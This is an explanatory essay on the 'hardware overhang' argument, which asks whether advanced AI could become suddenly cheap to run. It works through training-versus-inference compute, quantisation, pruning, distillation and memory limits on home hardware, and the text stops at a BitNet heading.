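# The hardware overhang argument: could advanced AI become suddenly cheap to run?

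## What does the hardware overhang argument claim?

The hardware overhang argument claims that advanced AI could suddenly become much cheaper to run. Developers build today's AI systems as very large networks of adjustable numbers because they know how to train such networks, and the cost of running them had little to do with the choice. If a much cheaper form exists, and someone finds it after the first highly capable systems have appeared, a system that fills a rack of data-centre chips one year might run on a gaming PC a short while later. In the resulting "hardware overhang", far more hardware already exists than a capable AI needs, so many copies can run as soon as the software is ready.

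The argument matters most to people who think about how to control AI, because many proposals assume that dangerous systems will need large, expensive machines that an inspector could find.

### Networks, training and running

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The input, such as a piece of text, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies that list by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and passes the new list to the next layer. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of parameters or more. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are fragments that average about three-quarters of a word.

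Before training, a neural network's parameters are random and its output is noise. Training means showing the network examples, measuring how far its output is from the right answer, and moving every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers call this procedure gradient descent, and they repeat it over trillions of tokens to train a large language model.

Gradient descent requires the calculation to be differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly with its parameters, so that the training software can work out which way to move each one. A rule such as "answer yes if the number is above 5" isn't differentiable, and shifting the threshold to 5.01 changes nothing for almost every example, so there is no slope to follow. Designers therefore use smooth or nearly smooth curves where an ordinary programmer would write a hard rule. They also store the parameters as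 floating-point numbers, a computer's approximation of real numbers, which allow very small adjustments.

Running a network, also called inference, is simpler than training it. The parameters stay fixed, and the network takes in text and produces one token at a time. Most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which the textbook chapter *AI Acceleration* counts among the most demanding tasks in inference. Accelerators are chips built for that arithmetic, and the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres are the best-known kind. Work is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it does each second.

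"Running cost" here means the computation, memory and energy needed to produce a given amount of output at a given quality. The definition includes quality because it is easy to reduce a network's running cost by making its output worse.

### The argument in six steps

1. Developers can only build what they can train. Gradient descent needs a differentiable calculation with a great many parameters, so the first capable systems will be large networks, whatever else might have done the job.
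2. That form is wasteful to run. A language model with 10¹¹ parameters, all of them in use for every token, spends about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP on a token even when the token is the answer to a small sum that a pocket calculator can do.
3. A much cheaper equivalent exists. It might be a smaller network, or something that is no longer a network at all, such as a circuit of logic gates, a lookup table or an ordinary program.
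4. People, or AI systems working for them, can find the cheaper form once the network exists. They can put any number of questions to the finished network and take it apart to see how it works.
5. The hardware for the cheaper form is already in homes and offices.
6. So the running cost of advanced AI could fall quickly, as fast as people can copy software, without a single new chip factory.

The argument has no canonical text. Parts of it appear in essays, forum threads and encyclopedia entries from about 2010 onwards, most of which predate large language models or mention differentiability only in passing. Some writers argue that early AI will be inefficient but don't explain why, while others explain how to shrink a network but don't consider how well home hardware could run the result.

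Step 1 roughly describes how developers work. Most of the disagreement is about steps 3 and 4, because one could be true without the other, even though they seem closely linked. For example, every computer program has a shortest equivalent, but mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find it. Similarly, a version of a capable AI that needs little computing power could exist without anyone being able to find it.

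The word "equivalent" is also ambiguous. On a strict reading, the more efficient system has to give the same outputs as the network, or nearly the same. On a loose reading, it only has to be as competent, by whatever method. The loose reading makes step 3 much easier to believe, because any design counts, but it makes step 4 harder, because the finished network is no longer a blueprint. Evidence about shrinking networks bears on the strict reading. The loose reading can be assessed using estimates based on the brain, such as those that lead Steven Byrnes and Eliezer Yudkowsky to think a home computer could be enough, and tests of new programs on old machines, such as Michael Hippke's chess measurement.

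Step 6 adds a claim about speed that does not follow from the other five steps, because a cost can fall a thousandfold over fifteen years without surprising anyone.

### One word, several situations

Researchers use "overhang" in several different senses, and the term has no agreed definition, according to the forum post *taboo compute overhang*. Its author asked some friends what the term meant, and the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thought this concept useless because how much hardware is enough depends on how good the methods are.

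In the oldest sense of the term, a hardware overhang exists when enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems is already available by the time somebody develops the software. *Hardware overhang* (2018), an entry from the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, uses this definition. Such an overhang could arise if chips kept getting cheaper for decades before anyone worked out how to write a capable AI. One powerful system would then very soon be followed by many more. AI Impacts contrasts this with a case where the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare.

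Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described a "computing overhang" of this kind in 2012, before the entry was written. In 2010, Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman gave a talk on what they called a software-limited singularity, meaning a runaway growth of machine intelligence that has to wait for software. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), gives their conclusion that an early singularity would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one, because less hardware would have accumulated by the time the software was ready.

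Debates about pausing AI involve a different kind of overhang. If governments halted large training runs for five years while factories kept making chips, developers could afterwards jump straight to a run far larger than the last one. *taboo compute overhang* defines this overhang as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Some people have concluded that AI should advance as fast as possible, so that the best systems always use most of the available hardware and no surplus builds up.

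The online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disputes that conclusion on a page titled *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* It notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the argument in 2023 and then set about building far more computing hardware, which is hard to reconcile with a worry about unused chips piling up. Its more interesting reply is that keeping the hardware busy gives no protection. An AI that needs a large fraction of the world's computing power might be clever enough to discover new algorithms and chip designs that make such systems cheaper to run, and a thousand smarter-than-human systems could follow soon after.

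The two remaining meanings concern the system itself. One is that training a network costs far more than running it. The other, the subject of the six steps, is that a trained system can later become much cheaper to run. People often confuse the two, and a calculation is the quickest way to tell them apart.

### What a training cluster can do on the day after

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on AI, coined the phrase "neural net overhang" while discussing GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to train and pennies to run, and Gwern estimated that creating a powerful network costs millions of times as much as running it. Anyone with enough hardware to create such a network therefore already has enough to run many copies of it.

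The size of the gap follows from two rules of thumb. When a network processes a token, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so running it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training includes this forward pass, followed by a backward pass that calculates how to adjust each parameter. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token in total.

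Take a network of 10¹¹ parameters, 10¹³ tokens of training text and a training run of 100 days.

- Training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A hundred days are 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster must sustain about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
- One token of output takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP.
- The cluster can therefore produce about 3.5 million tokens a second.

At 10 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, that comes to roughly 350,000 streams of text. The number of parameters cancels out of the calculation, so a cluster that trained a network of any size on a certain quantity of text can use it to write three times that quantity in the same period. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took as much computation as writing 900 billion tokens. A hundred pages are perhaps 60,000 tokens, so training took about 15 million times as much computation as writing a hundred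 pages, which fits Gwern's "millions".

Nothing in this calculation involves making the network smaller or smarter. The copies are exact copies, at full size and full price.

devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, reached a similar number by another route. The post starts from Meta's Llama 3, a language model with 70 billion parameters that trained on about 24,000 accelerators, and takes 2,000 tokens a second as the output of one accelerator. At 40 tokens a second for each copy, one chip serves 50 copies and the cluster serves 1.2 million. The post concludes that if an approach like today's language models ever reaches AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most human intellectual work), the training hardware will be able to run copies of it in the millions.

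Both calculations assume that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it, but they are usually less efficient. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so the cluster can process thousands of tokens in parallel. A running model has to generate each token before it can start the next, and the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. One participant in the discussion of devrandom's post estimated that generating tokens is three to ten times less efficient than reading them. If it is ten times less efficient, the 350,000 streams become 35,000.

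Memory can be a tighter constraint than that. Each stream needs its own working memory for the text it has handled so far, and copies cannot share most of it. Another participant imagined an AGI with 100 trillion parameters in which each copy's private memory took up just one per cent of the total. A million copies would then need about ten million accelerators. The rules of thumb also leave out the computation needed to look back over long texts, which grows with their length. Nor is a stream of text equivalent to a worker, because a system that reasons at length before it answers may use tens of thousands of tokens on one reply.

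None of this closes a gap of many thousands unless private memory dominates, as in the pessimistic example. But it does show that whether one cluster could run a million minds depends on the network's design as well as the compute used to train it.

The calculation gives little reason to think the example network could run on a home computer. The network would still fill 200 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, and the best gaming graphics cards have about 32. Processing speed is less of an obstacle, since generating 10 tokens a second takes only 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s and a good gaming card can do many times that. Running the network on such a machine at a useful speed would require changing the network itself.

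A commenter on the AI Impacts blog argues that the mismatch between the computing power needed to train a model and to run it matters because a single training run can take the world from nobody having an ability to anyone with the parameters being able to use it on a large scale. Beyond that, the commenter thinks small changes in the ratio matter little, and the absolute cost of running the model matters more.

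### The claim that running gets cheaper later

LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, has an encyclopedia entry on *computing overhang* that comes close to the six-step argument. In the entry, new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did, so an AGI can run on a small fraction of the easily available hardware. Its example is a standard production planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. However, the example covers only one well-defined mathematical problem, and the gain was spread over fifteen years.

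A fuller version of the reasoning appeared in 2014, in an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One participant argued from experience as a programmer that developers first want something that works, so they use whatever code is available and improve its speed only after proving the concept. The participant had seen a hopelessly slow database query finish in a few seconds after a reorganisation of the tables, and had seen similar gains from noticing that a large matrix was mostly zeros. The participant therefore forecast that optimisation would make a prototype AI run about a thousand times more efficiently within perhaps two years. Over the same period, a rich backer could supply a thousand times more hardware by increasing the investment from $100 million to $100 billion. Together, these changes would increase effective computing power a millionfold without the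 AI having to improve itself.

Another member of the group asked why developers would not have done most of this optimising on the way to human-level AI. A slow prototype is plausible as a small team's first success, but it fits poorly with an industry that has sold access to its systems for years and pays for every wasted operation. The forecaster partly conceded the point by saying that the gain might never come if an AGI were assembled from six mature components with a little linking code. The forecaster based the thousandfold figure on recollections of their own and other people's software, and did not guarantee it.

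Gwern's remarks, from the early 2020s, name specific techniques where the programmer had only a hunch. These techniques compress a trained network, making it smaller or cheaper to run while keeping it a network. The main ones are quantisation, which stores parameters in fewer bits, pruning, which deletes parameters (Gwern's word is "sparsifying"), and distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. Gwern held that the surest way to get a small, fast model is to train a big, slow one first, and that distilled copies are often extremely small, with as little as a hundredth of the original's size or computation. This is the most concrete form of step 4, in which the expensive network is used to make the cheap one.

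A critic immediately challenged the claim, pointing to Google's Switch Transformer, where a copy five times smaller lost most of the larger network's gain in quality. Gwern replied, citing the same research, that a copy with 99 per cent fewer parameters still kept about a third of the gain. Both statements are true of the experiment, and the second result is impressive, but running costs should be compared between systems of equal quality, and the smaller copy is worse than the original.

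All of that concerns what people can do to an existing network. Participants in a 2023 forum exchange debated how far the first AGI might be from the best possible design. One side argued that people will build the first AGI in a rush, without a theory of what they are doing. In this view, the first AGI systems could then do the equivalent of centuries of thinking. They would work out the theory and might design an AGI that runs on an RTX 2070, a 2018 gaming card with 8 gigabytes of memory. That AGI would be a new design, not a compressed version of the original network.

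The sceptic replied by comparing neural networks to steam engines. The sceptic said that Thomas Newcomen's early engine turned about 0.5 per cent of its heat into work and that modern ones reach 91 per cent, so three centuries of engineering yielded about two orders of magnitude. The 91 per cent figure is too high. Good steam power plants today convert a little under half of their heat, which is still nearly a hundredfold improvement. Pruning and lower precision might together improve a neural network's efficiency by about as much. If a human-level system needed 800 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators for its memory, fitting it onto the gaming card would take an 8,000-fold cut in memory and, on the sceptic's figures, a 5,300-fold cut in arithmetic. The sceptic could not rule that out but thought it unlikely.

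The analogy breaks down because physics limits how much work anyone can get from a given amount of heat, but we have no theory of how much computation a given level of competence requires. An engineer in 1712 with the right theory could have calculated how much improvement was still possible. The other side made this point and concluded only that the number of factors of ten remaining in AI is very uncertain. As a hint of how much might remain, it noted that networks with about 50 million parameters play good Go, while language models roughly ten thousand times larger only loosely imitate people who play about as well. However, Go is a narrow game with fixed rules, and the large models can do a great deal besides playing it.

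## Why would a trained network be a costly way to run a skill?

The first two steps of the argument are that developers build large networks because they know how to train them, and that these networks are wasteful to run. If so, gradient descent should need something that a finished network doesn't. The candidates are smooth functions, finely graded numbers and spare parameters.

### Training needs a slope

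A hard threshold, such as the rule "answer yes if the number is above 5", gives gradient descent no slope to follow. If the input is 4 and the right answer is yes, lowering the threshold doesn't reduce the error until the threshold drops below 4, and then the error disappears all at once.

If we replace this sudden step with an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−(x−t)), where x is the input and t the threshold, the output is 0.269 with t at 5 and 0.289 with t at 4.9. The second answer is still bad, but it is slightly better, and gradient descent needs only that slight improvement. A logic gate has the same problem as the step, because its output is always exactly 0 or 1 and the software can't try anything halfway between an AND gate and an OR gate.

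Developers could train a network without slopes by nudging one parameter at a time, running the network and keeping the change if the error falls. But a single round of adjustments to 10¹¹ parameters would then take 10¹¹ runs, while the backward pass finds every slope with about as much computation as two runs. Varying all the parameters at random and averaging the results also works, and takes much less computation than testing them one at a time. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a small language model with 8-bit integer weights that learned to predict text without gradients. The largest run used about a million random variations at a time and took around 180 times the GPU-hours of the ordinary method.

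Geoffrey Hinton proposed another trick, the straight-through estimator, in a 2012 lecture, and *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) wrote it up. The network applies the hard threshold when it calculates its output, but on the way back the software treats the threshold as a straight line so that a slope comes through. This slope is false. It still points in the right direction with a single layer of units, but that isn't guaranteed with more layers. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (2019) proves that a well-chosen version points in a direction that reduces error in a simple two-layer network, and that a badly chosen one becomes unstable near some solutions. According to *Globally Optimal Training of Neural Networks with Threshold Activation Functions* (2023), such workarounds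 still miss the best settings.

Step 1 is therefore too strong if it means that developers can train only smooth functions. They can also train hard-edged systems, including networks of logic gates, but doing so takes more computation or is less reliable. A company trying to build the most capable model it can has had little reason to accept these drawbacks.

### Training needs finer numbers than running

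A floating-point number consists of significant digits and a power of two, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow as the numbers get larger. The bfloat16 format, which Google developed for its AI chips, uses 16 bits and stores seven binary digits after the point. This gives it 128 steps between 1 and 2, each about 0.008.

If a weight stored in bfloat16 is 1.0 and gradient descent computes an increase of 0.001, the result rounds back to 1.0 and the update is lost. After a thousand such updates the weight should be 2.0, but it is still 1.0. Near 1.0, 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000001 apart, by the formula in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026), so they would record every update. The gaps are smaller for smaller weights, so whether an update is lost depends on its size relative to the weight. In bfloat16, an update is lost if it is less than roughly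 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of the weight.

In *Revisiting BFloat16 Training*, Zamirai, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, an early language network, with every number in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Its accuracy on new examples was 7 per cent lower than with 32-bit training. When they kept only the weights in 32 bits and did everything else in 16, models matched 32-bit training. Evidently the multiplications can use less precise numbers, but the weights need the extra precision to accumulate many small changes. A finished network's weights no longer change, so this reason for keeping them in 32 bits no longer applies.

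Some methods get around the problem even in training. One is to round at random, so that 1.001 goes up to the next step about one time in eight and down to 1 otherwise, which is right on average. This matched 32-bit accuracy in five of the seven applications Zamirai and colleagues tried. Saving the lost remainder in a second 16-bit number closed the remaining gaps, but each weight and its remainder then take up 32 bits together.

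Developers have since trained models at much lower precision. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens with most of its multiplications in 4-bit numbers. It scored 62.58 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62 for the same model trained in 8 bits. However, the main copy of the weights stayed in 32 bits. About a sixth of the main layers also stayed in 16 bits, because training broke down when all of them used 4. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem even with an improved recipe. Training of an 8-billion-parameter model broke down after 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4-bit numbers.

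Training needs more numerical precision than running a model does. But storing weights in 4 bits instead of 32 makes them only eight times smaller, and companies that serve models already use quantisation to get much of that saving, so little of it remains to produce a sudden future drop in running costs.

### Spare parameters

The third candidate, that networks are trained with far more parameters than the skill needs, could matter far more. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) argues that deep learning is computationally expensive "by design", and illustrates this with a simulation in which only ten of 1,000 possible parameters matter. A model that starts with the right ten reaches a certain accuracy after 15 observations. An expert's model with nine right and one wrong learns quickly and then stalls. A model with all 1,000 needs 1,500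 observations to match the first, or 175 if its training penalises unnecessary parameters. This last approach doesn't require anyone to know in advance which parameters matter, but it has to start with all 1,000 to find the ten that do.

This is a small example of the hardware overhang argument, because after training one could discard the other 990 and run the model at a hundredth of the cost. But Thompson and colleagues built the ten-in-a-thousand pattern into their simulation, and nobody knows whether language or reasoning has a similarly small core.

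Some of the older evidence for surplus parameters also comes from networks unlike today's. Thompson and colleagues cite an image-recognition network with 480 million parameters for 1.2 million training images, or 400 parameters per image. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. An image and a token don't carry the same amount of information, but a network trained on that much data per parameter has far fewer surplus parameters.

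Spare parameters may help during training because a large network contains so many smaller ones that at least one is likely to start with random values that let it learn well. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed this explanation, the lottery ticket hypothesis, in 2018. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their original random values, and trained it again. On small image-recognition tasks, networks with less than 10 to 20 per cent of the weights learned as well as the full network, but they did worse when given new random values. The hypothesis is plausible because there are about 10²³ ways to choose ten connections from 1,000, compared with fewer than 200,000 ways to choose ten from 20.

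Zhuang Liu and colleagues soon found that with a better-chosen learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the lucky starting values gave no advantage over fresh ones. Frankle, Carbin and others found that in larger image networks, resetting the weights to their starting values didn't work, so they had to reset them to their values from shortly after training began. The reliable way to find a winning ticket is still to train the whole network first, so the hypothesis never gave developers a way to skip that expensive stage.

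In practice, a small network still often can't be trained directly to the quality that people reach by shrinking a large one. Gwern's index page *Neural Net Sparsity* gives the usual explanation, that extra parameters make the error landscape smoother. When training can adjust billions of parameters, some change nearly always reduces the error, whereas a small network can get stuck.

The observation has exceptions, as Liu's experiments show, and a small network may fall short only because it had too little training. This matters because if developers could train the small network directly, they would have no reason to build the large one. Without that expensive stage, there would be no sudden fall in cost.

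### What it costs to use a parameter

Lemieux and Overton list the energy, in femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule), that basic operations use on chips made with 7-nanometre technology.

| Operation | Energy (fJ) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 7 |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 70 |
| Multiply two bfloat16 numbers | 210 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 1,310 |
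| Read 64 bits from a small memory on the chip | 7,500 |
| Read 64 bits from an accelerator's main memory | 350,000 |
| Read 64 bits from ordinary PC memory | 1,300,000 |

Multiplying shorter numbers takes less energy because hardware multiplication resembles long multiplication on paper, where every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits and a bfloat16 number has eight, so multiplying two bfloat16 numbers involves one-ninth as many pairs of digits and uses about one-sixth as much energy.

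Fetching a network's parameters from memory takes far more energy than calculating with them. A 64-bit read brings in four bfloat16 parameters and uses 87,500 femtojoules per parameter, while multiplying and adding with one parameter uses about 320. A network of 10¹¹ parameters generating text for a single user would use roughly 9 joules per token to fetch its parameters and 0.03 to calculate with them.

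The need to read weights from memory also limits a network's speed. Patel and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that the chip loads each weight, uses it once and has to load it again for the next token. With 16-bit parameters, that means one FLOP for every byte. An H100 can do about 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory, so with one user its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that this imbalance grew between 2012 and 2022, as the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth only 17-fold.

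Data centres reduce this problem by serving many users at once, so they can use each parameter in hundreds of calculations every time they read it from memory. A home user with one conversation open can't share the reads with other users. The main constraint at home is therefore having to read 200 gigabytes from memory for each token, and the 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token in step 2 hardly matter.

### Chips that favour one kind of work

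A version of a skill that needs fewer operations may still run no faster. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available machines. Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades. Their main algorithms existed by the late 1980s, but processors of the time were poor at multiplying large tables of numbers, and progress stalled until researchers adopted graphics chips made for video games. Chips called accelerators are now designed around the networks already in use, which puts new designs at a disadvantage. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on accelerators.

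An ordinary program would start at a similar disadvantage. *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, puts the energy for one instruction on an ARM processor at 250 picojoules, of which a 16-bit addition uses 0.032. Nearly all the rest is overhead, such as fetching and decoding the instruction. A chip that multiplies whole blocks of numbers with one instruction spreads the overhead across all of them, reducing it to about 22 per cent of the energy used for the useful work. On Dally's figures, a program would have to do the job in very roughly a hundredth as many steps as the network before it saved any energy on calculation.

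Pruning has a related problem. Deleting 90 per cent of a network's 16-bit weights, wherever they are, leaves 1.6 bits per original weight. But the positions of the remaining weights must also be stored, and a simple map of used and unused positions adds another bit per original weight, so the saving is about sixfold rather than tenfold. Chips also handle the scattered pattern badly, which was true when Hooker wrote and, according to Patel and Singh, still is. They do better with regular patterns, such as keeping two weights out of every four, but that only halves the number of weights.

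Lookup tables are limited by how memory works. Ordinary PC memory delivers at least 64 bytes per read, so a program that needs one 2-byte number from a random location discards 31/32 of what it fetches.

Chipmakers adapt hardware to popular methods. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators multiply 4-bit numbers at least four times as fast as 16-bit ones. A chip built only for longer numbers gains much less from using 4-bit ones because, as IBM Research's *How low-precision computing boosts efficiency* explains, it still uses its full-size multipliers. But the hardware overhang argument can't rely on future chips. In step 5, the machines are already in people's homes, so the efficient form has to suit those machines. A form that takes up fewer bytes could still be the better choice for them even if its arithmetic is inefficient, since a home machine running a large network has spare arithmetic capacity.

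### From a rack to a home computer

Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models, but Patel and Singh mention reports of a trillion parameters or more. The table compares a network of that size with the 32 GB of memory on the best gaming cards to show how large a reduction the argument needs.

| Bits per parameter | Size of a trillion parameters | Multiple of a 32 GB card |
|---|---|---|
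| 16 | 2,000 GB | 62.5 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 15.6 |
| 1 | 125 GB | 3.9 |

At 16 bits per parameter, the network would fill the memory of 25 H100s. Even at one bit per parameter, the least that can distinguish two values, it would need about four times the card's memory. Fitting every parameter on the card would mean storing them at an average of a quarter of a bit each. The alternative is to keep 4-bit parameters and reduce their number to 64 billion, a sixteenth of the original.

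The target size is even smaller, because the card must also hold the conversation's working memory. By Patel and Singh's figures, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 uses about half a gigabyte for 4,000 tokens and would use 17 GB for 128,000. Arithmetic is still a smaller obstacle than memory, even at this size, since 10 tokens a second take 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

Many recent models don't use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion per token, so a network using all of them would do 3.6 times as much arithmetic. But the next token may need different experts, so all 93 GB of parameters must stay readily available. Ma and Patterson observe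 that this design helps training but makes models harder to run, because they need more memory. Developers have therefore already removed part of the waste described in step 2, but they have often used the saving to build networks that are even harder to fit on a home graphics card.

A gaming PC can get round the card's limit by using its ordinary memory, which is larger and slower. Ma and Patterson list a 64 GB module that delivers 51 GB a second. Two of these would just hold the trillion parameters at one bit each. If the network used every parameter for every token, the PC would take over a second to read them, so it would write less than one token a second. If the network were a mixture of experts that used 3 per cent of its parameters at a time, the same PC could write about 25 tokens a second. A mixture-of-experts design can therefore make slow memory useful, though it doesn't reduce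 the amount needed. However, Lemieux and Overton report that the price of such memory rose fivefold between September 2025 and August 2026.

### Knowledge takes up room

Some of a network's size may be needed to store information, rather than being a by-product of training as assumed so far. A large language model can supply the dates of minor battles, the side effects of thousands of drugs and the quirks of obscure programming libraries. Facts like these don't follow from one another, so they can't be compressed below a certain size, whether they are stored in a network, a circuit or a program. If a trillion-parameter model held one bit of such information per parameter, anything that held as much would need at least 125 GB.

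A defender of the argument can reply that a capable AI doesn't need all those facts in fast memory. It could look them up, as a doctor looks up rare drugs, and a home PC can store several terabytes on a solid-state drive. Reading a whole trillion-parameter network, stored at 16 bits per parameter, from such a drive at 4 GB a second would take more than eight minutes per token, but fetching one article takes a fraction of a second. On the loose reading of "equivalent", a small system that reasons well and looks things up would qualify.

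The minimum size of that system depends on how much knowledge good reasoning requires. A programmer who has to look up every function, for example, works slowly and may not know what to look for. Nothing in gradient descent makes a network store its facts and skills in separate parameters, so moving the facts to a drive would first require a way to separate them from the skills.

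## How far can a trained network be shrunk?

A trillion-parameter network stored at 4 bits per parameter has to shrink about sixteenfold to fit on the best gaming card. The main ways to compress a network are quantisation, pruning and distillation. Companies use all three routinely, so there is plenty of evidence about how much each can shrink a network, though most of it comes from networks much smaller than the largest.

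### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantisation replaces each weight with a small whole number and keeps one shared scale for a group of weights. Suppose a group contains the weights 0.70, 0.34 and 0.24, and each must fit in 4 bits. A simple scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The largest weight sets the scale at 0.70/7 = 0.1, and dividing each weight by the scale and rounding gives 7, 3 and 2. When the network runs, the computer multiplies these by the scale to get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. If every input is 1, the three weights now contribute 1.20 to the sum instead of 1.28.

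Better methods correct the error as they go. GPTQ, one of the most widely used, rounds the weights in order and adjusts those it hasn't reached yet to make up for the error so far. In the example, rounding 0.34 down to 0.3 leaves a shortfall of 0.04. GPTQ would add this to the 0.24, and the resulting 0.28 rounds to 0.3, so the sum is 1.30. The third weight is now further from its original value, but the output is closer to the right one. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) describes a general shift from early methods, which minimised the error in the weights, to newer ones, which minimise the error in each layer's output, estimated by running sample text through the network.

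At 2 bits, the same scheme can use only the values −1, 0 and 1. The scale becomes 0.70, the weights become 0.7, 0 and 0, and the sum falls from 1.28 to 0.70. Carrying the error forward brings the sum to 1.40, which is much closer but still about 9% too high.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, ran more than 800 tests to measure what share of its score above random guessing each model kept after quantisation. The table shows their results from using GPTQ to quantise Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

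| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7% | 100.1% | 100.2% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

Reducing a trained network's precision to 8 bits doesn't hurt its performance, and reducing it to 4 bits hurts only a little once the model has a few billion parameters. Performance is clearly worse at 3 bits, and at 2 bits every model performs close to chance.

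Larger models lose less performance at 3 bits. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier results in which 3-bit GPTQ cut the average score of Llama 3.1 from 73.7 to 59.2 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter version, but only from 79.0 to 77.0 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version. Their own measurements suggest that this is because rounding introduces smaller errors in each layer of a large model and later layers amplify those errors less. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) argues that compression hurts more as models grow, but its quantisation tests round only selected attention heads, the parts of a network that fetch information from earlier in the text.

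The choice of method matters as much as size. When weights were cut from 4 bits to 3, plain rounding lost a median of 43.7 percentage points, GPTQ lost 12.7 and a method called SpQR lost 5.9. SpQR keeps the most sensitive weights at higher precision, so a "3-bit" SpQR model is somewhat larger than a true 3-bit model.

Mixture-of-experts models follow the same pattern. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) tests one that needs 96.8 GB at 16 bits and scores 72.7 on average. At 3 bits per expert weight, it needs 19.3 GB and scores 70.9. At 2 bits, it needs 13.1 GB and scores 58.7, though giving some experts more bits than others recovers about half of that loss for an extra 1.4 GB.

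### Training for low precision

If rounding a finished network's weights hurts its performance too much, developers can train the network with rounding applied. The software keeps a high-precision copy of every weight, rounds it each time the network produces output, and uses the straight-through estimator to pass a gradient back through the rounding step. Gradient descent then finds weights that still work after rounding.

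*QUASAR* (2026) compares reducing a model's precision after training with training it for low precision. The model it uses averages 46.1 on five mathematics tests at full precision. With GPTQ, which is applied after training, the average was 44.1 at 4 bits, 36.5 at 3 bits and 0.6 at 2 bits. The best method that trained for 2 bits recovered much of the loss, reaching 29.6. The remaining loss was proportionally much larger on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, the score fell from 22.9 to 4.0.

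Some developers now train for low precision before they release a model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an open-weight model with 116.8 billion parameters, nearly all of them expert weights stored at 4.25 bits each. The extra quarter of a bit is each weight's share of an 8-bit scale used by a group of 32 weights. The file takes up about 65 GB, but would take up 234 GB at 16 bits. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, also trained the experts of its V4 models for 4 bits, and the larger of the two, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Users can't make such models four times smaller by quantising them to 4 bits, because the developer has already done so.

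The saving in memory is also larger than the gain in speed. DeepSeek notes that on current chips, multiplying V4's 4-bit weights by 8-bit inputs is no faster than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. Even where a chip multiplies 4-bit numbers faster, the overall gain can be small. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that switching most multiplications to 4 bits made a training run only about 20 per cent faster. A home user gains more than that, because reading the weights from memory is the main constraint at home.

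### BitNet

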